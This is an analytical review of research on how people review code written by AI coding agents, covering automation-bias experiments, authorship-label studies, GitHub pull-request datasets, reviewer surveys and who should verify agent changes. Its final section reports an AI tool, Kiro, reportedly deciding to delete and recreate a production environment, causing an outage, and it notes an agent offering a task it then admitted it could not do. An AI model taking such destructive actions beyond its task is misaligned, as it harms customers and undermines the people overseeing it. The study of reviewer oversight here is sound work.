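The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. The published test statistic corresponds to about 0.07 in the usual two-sided test. The formal comparisons of area and time also left out the last quarter, when the robot missed defects, so a late drop in effort could have gone undetected.

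Although participants slackened and missed more defects when checking after the robot, the two together still found more than a person working alone. In the last quarter, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects and participants found another 3.3 on average, for a total of about 93% if they left the robot's correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80%.

It is unclear whether people rely more on a robot than on a human colleague. In Cymek's letter search, second inspectors with a supposedly human partner found about as many unmarked targets as people working alone. But letters in noisy images were much harder to find than defects on circuit boards, and both experiments were small. A 2020 experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, which Cymek and colleagues describe, included both kinds of partner. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls, first alone and then with a person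 or a robot. Their output and error rates did not change, although those with a robot tended to report the least effort. Because the task did not involve checking, the experiment is weak evidence about approvers.

### The same code with a different label

AI-written code may be easier or harder to read than human code, which makes it difficult to tell whether reviewers are responding to the code or to its author. Changing only the label that says who wrote the code avoids this problem.

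*Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment of this kind. Thirty-seven computer science students lay in a brain scanner and accepted or rejected 60 small pull requests, each shown with a picture of a woman, a man or a computer as its supposed author. The computer represented automated repair tools, which generate fixes for bugs. People had written all of the code, and different students saw different supposed authors for the same pull request.

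| Stated author | Average time per pull request | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 20.8 seconds | 84.4% |
| Man | 21.7 seconds | 79.7% |
| Machine | 21.7 seconds | 78.0% |

Students spent as long on code labelled as a machine's as on code labelled as a man's. They accepted 1.7 percentage points less of the machine-labelled code, but with about 570 judgements for each label, that gap could easily be chance. Acceptance differed significantly among the three labels, mostly because students accepted more of the code labelled as a woman's. The stated author did not significantly affect overall gaze measures among the 24 students with usable eye-tracking data. The brain-scan analysis compared only code labelled as women's and men's, so it provides no evidence about machine authors.

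In a survey afterwards, 23 comments described the machine's changes as worse than the human ones and 8 described them as better, although only four students said they would take such a label into account. Despite this stated distrust, the students spent almost the same time on both kinds of change. However, each pull request stayed on the screen for only 25 seconds, so a suspicious student could not have looked for much longer. Huang and colleagues did not measure how many faults the students found.

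Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) found in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* that reviewers behaved differently depending on where they believed a patch had come from. According to a later summary of the results, reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought the patch was automated. That could be a sensible response to distrust, but only if the tests cover what matters, and the tests for the shop's migration did not.

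The summary comes from *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), which reports a label experiment with working professionals. The 32 participants came from 20 organisations and averaged seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes per file. In two of the files, a highlighted comment attributed one or two passages to a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. All the code came from open-source projects and predated current AI coding tools. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without.

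The label made reviewers look at passages for longer. The increase was negligible for very short passages, but one 25-line passage received about 15 seconds (60%) more. The reviewers' saccades, the eye's jumps between resting points, did not change in length. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of thorough reading and conclude that reviewers spent more time without being more thorough. This conclusion may be too strict, because someone who read the same lines twice with equal care would also take longer without changing the length of their jumps.

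It is also unclear whether distrust caused the extra time. The label was conspicuous and came with a prompt, which 14 participants used in their review. Seven of them treated the prompt at least partly as a requirement, and the researchers saw people in this group looking back and forth between the prompt and the code. A fairer comparison would have highlighted human-written passages too and given each a description of similar length.

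The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score participants on finding them, and told them so. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs. This makes a benefit plausible, although people also tend to linger on a fault after noticing it.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) varied the code author's job title and whether the author had used AI. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of which had two to four planted bugs. The author's seniority biased participants' ratings, but disclosing AI use did not. As the title implies, this may hold only where AI use has become normal. Ratings also don't measure detection, since two reviewers can give code the same score when only one of them has found the bug.

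These experiments offer at best modest support for the prediction that reviewers take extra care with a machine's work. In one, professionals looked longer at supposedly AI-written code. In another, students had little chance to do so, and in a third, disclosing AI involvement did not change ratings. None shows that reviewers catch a larger share of the faults.

### Does AI-written code get less visual attention?

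The code review roadmap by Yang and colleagues states that AI-generated code receives less visual attention, which may indicate over-confidence. This appears to contradict the finding that people look longer at AI code. The roadmap's only source for the claim is *How Readable is Model-generated Code* (Al Madi, 2022), which did not study code review.

Al Madi had 21 students program the game Minesweeper, partly with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, and partly with another person. With a human partner, they typed for part of the time and watched and commented for the rest. The 15 students with usable eye-tracking data rested their eyes on each word or symbol for an average of 585 milliseconds with Copilot, compared with 696 milliseconds when they typed with a human partner and 664 when the partner typed.

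These students were producing code, so they were closer to operators than to approvers. They also tended to write more code in the same time with Copilot, so each word would get less attention even if they were just as careful overall. Al Madi saw some of them accept suggestions with little or no inspection, which is a better reason for concern, but did not count the faults they let through.

Other evidence about Copilot users points the other way. According to Khojah and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found that developers who knew they were checking and repairing AI-generated code searched harder and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments. But checking was those developers' task, whereas Al Madi's students were trying to build a game, and careful reading would have slowed them down. The same may be true of an operator who wants to finish a feature, so it would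 be risky to infer her behaviour from that of people researchers have asked to review code.

### General distrust and a polished change

In the survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored ones more. Neither programming experience nor review experience significantly predicted the difference.

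People do not reliably report how carefully they read code. Of Khojah and colleagues' 32 participants, 20 said that the label had not changed their approach, but they tended to pay brief extra attention to the labelled passages. Others said that they had read those passages more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they had spent more time on them. One test manager trusted AI code more than human code and claimed to pay it little attention unless there was time to spare, but spent longer on the two files with labels than on the two without.

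Approvers may also need to see something strange in an AI's change before they distrust it. One participant, a game developer, said that strangely complex code from a person probably had a reason behind it, whereas the same code from an AI would immediately look odd. The shop's migration contains nothing strange, and a model could write it as neatly as a senior developer.

A neat change from a human author suggests that she also took care over the parts nobody can see. An agent can produce neat code and a confident description whether or not it has checked anything, so approvers should give these signs less weight, but they may keep judging by them as before. Polish was already a poor way to tell human code from machine code in 2022. In a study by Al Madi that year, five programmers who did not know where the code samples came from rated Copilot's code about as readable as the human pairs'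 code.

A suspicious approver also needs to know what to look for. In Khojah and colleagues' study, participants who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style or inconsistency, while those who trusted it less looked for errors of logic. Many worked under company policies that called for extra care with AI code but didn't specify what that meant. Either kind of reviewer could spend an additional minute on the migration without checking how many rows it would delete. Telling reviewers to count those rows would help more than warning them that the agent is careless.

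### Visible errors and apparent reliability

The label experiments told people that a machine had written the code but gave them no record of its past performance. The robot experiment did give participants a record, since they saw three-quarters of the session's work before the robot missed anything. Neither kind of experiment shows what happens after a checker has caught the machine making mistakes.

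The best evidence on whether people take extra care after a careless first worker still comes from human partners. People did not reduce their effort when they followed Conte and Jacobs' unreliable first checker and, as Cymek notes, may even work harder after a poor one. If machines have the same effect, the prediction of extra care would hold for an agent whose faults regularly show up in review, but not for one whose faults are rare or hidden, even if the organisation has officially declared it careless.

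An experiment could separate the effect of being warned about an agent from the effect of seeing its mistakes. Researchers would tell half of the approvers that the agent is careless and tell the rest nothing. Within each half, some approvers would find obvious faults in the agent's early changes and others would find none. All of them would then review the same change, which would contain a serious but inconspicuous fault. If the warning works by itself, it should raise detection even among approvers who have seen only good work from the agent.

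### What these designs leave out

Little of this research involves repeated work with one agent. Khojah and colleagues' participants saw two AI-labelled files in an hour. Huang and colleagues' students judged 20 supposedly machine-written changes but never learned whether their decisions were right. The robot experiment came closest, with participants working after the same robot for about 90 minutes, and it is also the one in which detection fell. Approvers may work with an agent for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that reviewers' scrutiny declines as they handle more pull requests from agents.

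The time limits were not real deadlines either. A participant with ten minutes for a file has no colleague waiting for the release and no code of his own to finish, so he loses nothing by spending an extra 15 seconds. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) examines urgency, but its 37 participants were fixing bugs with help from a colleague or Copilot, so they were again more like operators. In an interview in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek named the laboratory setting as the robot experiment's main limitation and called for tests with skilled workers who routinely work alongside robots.

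The code experiments also measured only reading. Students in a brain scanner could not run the code, and Khojah and colleagues deliberately supplied no tests, so neither experiment shows whether a distrustful approver would try the change out.

Finally, these experiments mostly leave out the operator who, in practice, usually stands between the agent and the approver. The robot passed its boards straight to the person checking them, and most of the labels named a machine as the sole author. The experiment on seniority and AI disclosure is the closest to this arrangement. It presented a person with a job title who had or had not used AI, and it was the title that influenced the ratings. Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants likewise said that they read changes from senior or familiar colleagues less thoroughly. An approver may therefore respond more to a respected operator's name than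 to the agent's part in the change. Participants in Khojah and colleagues' study also disagreed about whether the original developer or the reviewer should verify AI-written code.

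## Records of pull requests written by agents

People in the experiments worked with a machine's output for an hour or two, but some developers on the code-hosting site GitHub have reviewed agents' changes for months, and the site keeps their comments and verdicts. Several research groups have studied these reviews using AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

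### Approval rises with experience

Yu and colleagues used AIDev to find out whether people scrutinise agents' changes less as they review more of them. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. Yu and colleagues compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half, and also split all the reviews into ten groups, from reviewers' earliest to their latest.

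| Measure | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median hours from opening to review | 3.9 | 13.5 | Halves |

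The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the first tenth of reviews to the last. The rise of 6.7 points between halves is more reliable, because every reviewer counts in both halves. Yu and colleagues do not say whether this is also true of the tenths. If they ranked reviews by how many the person had already written, the last tenth would come mostly from the busiest reviewers, who may have approved more from the start. Of all reviewers, 52% approved more often in their later half, 28% less often and 20% exactly as often.

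The approval rate can rise without reviewers letting more changes through. Over half of the reviews only commented, without approving the change or asking for changes, and a reviewer can post several reviews on one pull request. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of one in three. If they comment only once before approving, the rate is one in two, although they accept the change in both cases.

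The number of inline comments per review fell by 22%, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers inspected the code less. Comments fell most among reviewers whose approval rate rose most, and stayed about the same among those whose approval rate was stable. Some of this link is probably automatic, because reviewers usually have less to say about a change they approve than about one they object to. Fewer comments could also mean that reviewers found less to criticise.

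The waiting time rose by about 3.5 times, but it includes the time before the reviewer opened the change. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents' changes waited longer in the queue and then got less active attention. They did not measure reading time, so their only evidence for less active attention is the comments.

### Earned or reflexive approval

Yu and colleagues favour an explanation they call reflexive habituation, in which reviewers come to approve out of habit. But reviewers may have had good reason to approve more, since the agents received updates during 2025 and operators may have learned to use them better. In the worked example, too, a rational approver relaxes as the agent becomes more careful.

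Several of Yu and colleagues' checks bear on this dispute:

- Agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period, so easier changes are a less likely explanation. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The shop's migration had only some twenty lines.
- A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. For any one person, however, experience and date increase together, and the median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, which makes the two hard to separate.
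- People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, between 9 and 10 points. This suggests that the reviewers changed, but it would also happen if all three agents improved. Among all the repeat reviewers, only the rise for Copilot was statistically clear.
- Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. In January, reviewers approved in 30.7% of reviews of agents' changes and 37.8% of reviews of human ones. By June, agents were about 10 points ahead.

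The comparison with human-written changes is good evidence against a general drift towards leniency. It doesn't distinguish habituation from improvement, because either would raise approval for agents alone. It also compares whole groups of reviewers month by month rather than each reviewer over time, because only 26 people reviewed enough agent-written changes in both periods.

Developers may also have started giving agents the routine work and keeping the difficult work for themselves. That would raise the approval rate for agents' pull requests and lower it for people's, even if every reviewer kept the same standards.

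Learning by operators would fit all four checks. Operators who use agents for months learn which tasks the agents handle well and how to describe them. In a small project, the operator may also be the reviewer. His approvals would then rise with his own experience, for several agents at once, even if his changes did not get smaller and his opinion of colleagues' code did not improve.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of agents' code over time, and that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. They have good evidence that experienced reviewers approve in a larger share of their reviews, but much weaker evidence that those reviewers have stopped examining the code.

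### Faults after merging

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that developers fixed agents' changes more often than human ones in the same projects. Within 30 days, 22.9% of merged agent pull requests had a candidate fix and 4.5% had a verified one, with odds 1.41 and 1.62 times those for human changes, respectively. These figures give some reason to doubt that agents' changes deserved easier approval than people's.

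*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracks whether developers reverted, or undid, each of 26,283 merged pull requests within 90 days. They reverted Codex's changes at about half the rate of human-written changes, and Devin's at about 1.3 times that rate. The rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. If approval depended only on reliability, it should have risen more for Codex than for Devin. Yu and colleagues found rises of 1.8 points for Codex and 3.8 for Devin, but the margins of error are too wide for either result to be strong evidence.

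Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran a code-analysis tool on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. Most of the problems it flagged were "code smells" (signs of poor design). It flagged fewer bugs, but these were often severe. They conclude that a merge is not a reliable sign of good code.

None of these results shows whether more faults got through as reviewers gained experience. A first test would be to group merged changes by how many agent changes the approver had already reviewed, and compare how often each group needed a fix. A rate that rose with experience would support the reflexive explanation, but a flat or falling rate would be less conclusive, because improvements in the agents could offset worse reviewing.

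Suppose agents at first submit 20 faulty changes per 100, and reviewers stop 10 of them. Later the agents submit 10 faulty changes per 100, and reviewers stop 2. The number of faulty changes that get through has fallen from 10 to 8, so the project looks safer, but reviewers now catch 20% of the faulty changes instead of 50%.

To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many faults reached the reviewer and how many he missed. Independent engineers could examine a random sample of changes as first submitted, including ones that reviewers later rejected, without knowing the date or the verdict. If faulty submissions became rare enough to explain the extra approvals, better work by the agents or their operators justified those approvals. Approval had become reflexive if faulty submissions stayed as common and more of them got through. Both could be partly true, as in the example.

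### Who reviews agents' changes

Yu and colleagues studied changes that somebody reviewed, but many agents' changes have no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev and found no recorded review on 61% of them. Of the remaining 12,975, AI agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone 10%, and both 31%. People therefore left a recorded review on about 16% of all 33,596.

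The 33,596 pull requests include some that nobody merged, and Duma and colleagues counted a silent approval as no review, so these figures don't mean that most agent-written code goes live unread. Results also depend on the counting rule. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), which also covers 33,596 agent pull requests, counts 7,408 (22%) with reviewer feedback.

A comparison within the same projects gives a different impression, because human-written changes often lacked a visible human review too.

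| Pull requests in the same projects | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With a human reviewer on record | 30% | 31% |
| Share of reviewed changes that only AI reviewed | 58% | 53% |
| Share that only people reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Share that both reviewed | 34% | 22% |
| Share of people's comments that steer an agent | 26% | 2% |

People took part about equally often in changes written by agents and by humans, but in about a quarter of their comments on agents' changes they told an agent what to do, such as fix a formatting error or rerun the tests. Excluding these comments and commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent change and 0.74 per human change. These figures still overstate how much people judged the code, since they include remarks such as "done" and "thanks".

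An approver who tells an agent to add a missing check is still judging the code, having read it closely enough to notice the gap. Duma and colleagues sorted comments by looking for an agent's name beside a command, so they could not distinguish this approver from one who only asks the agent to try again. Steering comments therefore show a change in how people review, but not necessarily a decline in care.

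Other open-source projects show even less outside review. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people produced with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. With AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. For changes written without AI, less established contributors waited longer. If approvers had presumed that AI-written work was careless, they would probably have looked hardest at changes from contributors who knew the code least. But these contributors may also have made simpler changes.

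### Longer conversations and less scrutiny

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Conversations that a human reviewer began had 11.8% more rounds when they were about agent-written code than when they were about human-written code. This seems to contradict the idea that agents' changes get less attention.

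A "round" here is one comment, including the agent's own replies. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so those about agents' code averaged about 1.97. In two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code, the agent answered the reviewer's opening remarks and the exchange continued. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to create a separate pull request and then admitted that it couldn't. The reviewer had to put in extra effort, but not in examining the code.

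Zhong and colleagues also counted only conversations that somebody had started, so an approver who accepts an agent's change without commenting doesn't affect the average. Suppose reviewers start 50 conversations per 100 human-written changes and 30 per 100 agent-written ones. At Zhong and colleagues' average lengths, the human-written changes would get 88 comments and the agent-written ones 59, including the agents' own comments. The agent-written changes would get less discussion overall, even though their conversations would be longer on average.

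The comparison with Yu and colleagues is also indirect, because they followed the same people over time, while Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of code. Reviewers could discuss agents' changes at length at first and gradually do so less often, which would be consistent with both findings.

Reviewers also asked for clarification or reasons less often on agents' code, in 17% of opening comments compared with 31% on human-written code. They were more likely to give an agent a bare suggestion, without asking a question or naming a weakness. This agrees with the steering that Duma and colleagues found. The difference could matter for the shop's migration, where the most useful comment would be a question about how anyone knows that the unmatched orders are leftovers from old tests.

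Reviewers' opening remarks led directly to a related code change in 17.5% of conversations about agents' code, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. Many of the remaining conversations about agents' code continued, and some produced a change later, so the lower figure does not show that agents ignored those remarks.

### More changes than reviewers can discuss

People may also review less closely because they have too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

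By April 2026, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but its pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median length of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
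| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With silent human approval only | About 50% | About 50% |
| With automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This could happen without any growth in trust. If people have a fixed amount of time for thorough reviews, as in the queue model, a smaller share of changes will get a thorough review when the number of changes doubles. The same pressure could explain the longer waits and shorter comments that Yu and colleagues found. It would also call for a remedy other than rotating reviewers, which might break a habit but would not give anyone more time.

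He and colleagues also found longer discussion and thinner review in the same company. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision. Across the company, however, the share of changes with any written comment had almost halved.

An approver who sees that an AI tool has already checked a change may also assume that little remains to find, just as second checkers in the laboratory relied on a good partner. The study by He and colleagues did not test this, and the company also began approving some changes automatically, which reduced human review regardless of what approvers believed.

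Lighter review had no obvious effect on the company's quality figures. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. Authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. AI review may have made up for the lost human comments, operators may have tested well, or those comments might not have prevented many serious faults anyway.

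But merge and revert rates are weak measures of quality. A lenient approver merges bad changes as readily as good ones, and developers often fix a fault without reverting the change that caused it. He and colleagues point out that these rates miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The rates rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a gradual decline.

Review has also become thinner for code that is not known to come from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source projects run by AI developers and larger organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for changes without them. This looks more like general overload than special trust in agents. However, some changes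 without signs of AI use probably contained AI-written code, and longer changes can lower the figure even if reviewers write as many comments as before.

Changes with signs of AI use were less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each contributor equally, so it came mainly from people who submitted a great many changes. Review rates were lowest for accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed less than 30% of those changes in the full sample, although only about half had received a review even in early 2024.

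### Silent reading and operators' tests

The record of an approval does not show how long the approver spent on the change. Duma and colleagues would not count a silent approval as a review and He and colleagues would, but neither count shows whether the approver did their job. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that repository records reveal little about criteria that reviewers never express.

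Written comments are better evidence that somebody looked at the change, but they don't show what that person checked. An approver can correct a variable name in the migration without thinking about the deletion. Zhong and colleagues add that people may post comments written by an AI tool, so even a detailed comment from a human account doesn't prove that a person read the code.

An operator's tests, like a human author's, usually leave no record. She may have rejected three of the agent's versions before opening the pull request, or submitted its first attempt unread. When nobody else reviews the change, as with most of the merged changes in *On Autopilot?*, her private checks may be the only ones made by a human.

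Records of who wrote each commit, or saved change, don't show whether a person tested the code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, agents wrote an average of 87% of the commits added to agents' verified fixes between the first upload and merging. An operator who tested every version and told the agent what to correct would leave the same record as one who let it work alone. He et al. had unusually detailed logs of AI use, including accepted lines and money spent, but these didn't show whether developers had tested the result either.

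The missing information about operators' testing affects both sides of the dispute about approval. If operators began testing more thoroughly, reviewers who approved faster were responding to better work. If operators tested less because they expected an approver to catch mistakes, faster approval weakened a check when it was more needed. A company could find out by running the proposed experiment on authors' care with operators instead of authors.

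## What developers say, and what incident accounts show

Repositories rarely show whether an operator tested an agent's change, so researchers have to ask reviewers what they assume and what they demand. Two papers from October 2026 come close to asking this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* covers how reviewers decide to approve a change, and a companion paper by Rahman and colleagues covers which changes they agree to review at all. The same four researchers wrote both papers and report identical participant numbers, so the papers almost certainly describe a single survey and don't independently confirm each other.

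The survey drew 239 usable responses from software practitioners in 31 countries. The researchers emailed developers from open-source projects, including some known to receive agents' pull requests, and advertised on LinkedIn. Nearly half of the respondents said they had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered many questions twice, once about changes written by people and once about changes generated mainly by AI.

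### What reviewers want before approving

| Respondents who | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Ask the author or operator for clarification | 70.9% | 50.0% |
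| Block approval if they run out of time to verify something | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop reviewing when ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

For complicated logic, 52.6% of respondents said they sometimes trusted a human author's reasoning, while 15.0% said they trusted an AI's output if the tests passed. The two options were worded differently, which may explain part of the gap. Overall, 61.1% said they needed more evidence for AI-written changes. The worked example predicts that an approver will respond to a careless author in the same way.

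The respondents did not use more methods of checking, though. They selected about three on average for either kind of change. They ranked running the code higher among the ways they spend review time, but a ranking can't show whether they spent more minutes on it. More than half would approve an AI-written change mainly after thinking through the critical cases. That may not help with the shop's migration, because an approver who doesn't know that guests can check out without a customer record has no reason to think of that case.

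These answers may also describe standards that people would like to meet. The questionnaire put each question about human-written changes directly before the matching one about AI, which encouraged respondents to contrast the two. On GitHub, experienced reviewers approved agents' changes in a growing share of their reviews. The answers and the GitHub finding could both be true if reviewers start out strict and relax later.

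### Whom reviewers hold responsible

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 57.5% of reviewers said that the operator's expertise affected their initial trust in an AI-written change, compared with 32.3% for the tool's reputation. But they don't treat the operator as a full replacement for an author, since fewer would ask her to clarify the code. The paper suggests that reviewers can hold an operator responsible for a change without expecting her to be able to explain it.

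About twice as many respondents wanted an explicit ownership statement, such as "I can explain and maintain this change", for AI-written changes as for human-written ones (33.9% against 16.3%). About 13% wanted a named maintainer in both cases. Reviewers apparently want a personal commitment more than a named maintainer. However, the statement doesn't cover testing. The shop's operator could honestly sign it without counting the rows, and the approver might assume she had counted them.

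Some reviewers avoid that mistake by asking what checks were done. One respondent quoted by Rahman and colleagues asks "who reviewed the generated code and whether they tested it". Of 195 informative answers about how communication had changed, 60% described asking for tests or other proof that the change works. Another respondent would require generated migrations to include the size of the sample table. With that figure, the shop's approver would have known that the tests had run on a dozen orders.

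The survey gives some evidence that reviewers believe operators rely on them. Of 128 usable answers about unequal effort, 43% described strain or frustration from work that low-effort submissions had shifted onto the respondent. One respondent complained of acting as a "human debugger" for somebody else's bot. The researchers did not ask operators what they expected from reviewers.

More of those answers (57%) linked how much effort reviewers were willing to make with how much they could see the submitter had made. That complicates the worked example, where a careless author gives the approver reason to work harder. If approvers match the effort they see, a careless operator may get a less careful approver. But respondents mostly described giving less explanation and mentoring, and many said they still checked whether the change was safe to merge.

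The survey asked which kind of escaped defect felt more like the reviewer's failure, but *Plausible Is Not Enough* does not report the answers. The survey did not ask what respondents thought the operator had usually tested.

### Distrust without constant checking

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a January 2026 report for which SonarSource surveyed 1,100 developers. In the survey, 96% of respondents lacked trust in the functional correctness of AI code, while 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells code-scanning software, so it benefits when people worry about AI-written code.

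Since only 4% had that trust, at least 48% of respondents must have had doubts about AI code and still sometimes left it unchecked. This shows that distrust doesn't guarantee checking, so warning people that agents are unreliable may not be enough to make them check.

The gap does not show that half of developers submit untested code. Someone who checks everything except typo fixes does not "always" check, and a developer can also commit first and test before opening a pull request. Many of the 96% may have only slight doubts.

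The gap also doesn't show that developers skip checks because a reviewer will look at the change later. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that some of his clients complain of "lazy engineering", which he blamed on pressure to deliver faster. Developers under that pressure might skip the check even if nobody reviewed their work. To separate the two causes, SonarSource would have had to compare developers whose changes get reviewed with those whose changes don't.

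### Making the operator prove the change

Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories they examined. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use and 74% required human involvement. Some open-source projects also make the contributor responsible for understanding, validating and maintaining the code.

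Disclosure and involvement are weaker requirements than testing. A contributor can read through the migration and disclose that an agent wrote it, but never run it on real data. Rahman and colleagues summarise another study, by Chen and colleagues, that found more disclosure and richer review discussions in projects that adopted AI policies. That doesn't show that contributors tested more.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* that developers should test their changes before submitting them for review. He objects to large untested changes because they leave the real work to the reviewer. He wants developers to run each change and confirm that it works, then add an automated test that fails if someone removes the change. They should also include proof in the review, for example the commands they ran and the output. An agent can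 do much of this testing, but he thinks a person has to be accountable for the result.

This would help with false beliefs, because the approver could see what the operator had run instead of guessing. But the proof covers only the data used in the test. Suppose the shop's operator runs the migration on the test database and pastes the output, which shows that the script deleted no orders. Willison also tells developers to try unusual cases, so the operator might add an order without a customer. The script would delete it, as she wants, because she thinks such orders are leftovers. She could find out that she is wrong only by checking the production data.

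Five months later, Willison admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026) that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for production software. Agents kept getting routine work right, so he had begun to treat them like another team whose service he would use without reading its code. This made him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to protect. He also mentioned the "normalization of deviance", where people get used to skipping a precaution because nothing has gone wrong.

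The two posts don't strictly conflict, because he had asked developers to run their code, not to read every line. He relaxed because the agent seemed reliable, not because someone else would review the work. But if someone who publicly argues for operators' responsibility notices that he is checking less carefully, an organisation should expect the same from operators who care less about that responsibility.

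### Making a senior approver answerable

The main argument for putting the duty on a senior approver is that the operator may not know what to test. An agent lets a junior developer produce changes she couldn't have written herself. She can run the migration and count the rows, but the count means little unless she knows how many leftover orders to expect. A senior colleague who remembers that the shop allows guest checkout could spot the mistake from the description alone.

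The survey gives this some support. Of the 158 respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its business. Longer-serving engineers are more likely to have that knowledge. Rahman and colleagues also report that about 15% of 171 proposed team rules would send risky changes, such as those affecting permissions, to the responsible expert or stakeholder. An approver is also less eager than the operator to see the feature finished, and can refuse the release.

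The main drawback of requiring senior approval is the load on senior engineers, who are few. In the same survey, about a quarter of those 158 respondents complained about the size or number of AI-written changes. If a senior engineer has to approve every such change, each change gets less attention, as in the queue model. A senior approver also sees no more of the data than any other approver, and holding that person responsible gives the operator an excuse not to check it.

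The two duties needn't compete. The operator could supply the row count and name its source database, and the senior approver could judge whether the number makes sense. If the organisation asks only for a senior signature, it may get neither the count nor the judgement.

### Amazon's disruption in December 2025

Amazon is the best-known case in the debate over who should check an agent's work, though the company disputes much of the reporting. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that a system used by customers of Amazon's cloud division was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make changes, and it reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter.

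Amazon replied that the interruption was brief and affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It said no customers had asked about the interruption. The company blamed a misconfigured role, the set of permissions someone works under, and said the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage in its cloud division "entirely false".

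The two accounts of the cause are compatible. Excess permissions would explain how Kiro was able to delete an environment, and the agent's decision would explain why it did. TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion in its statement. A person with the same role could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but might not have chosen to.

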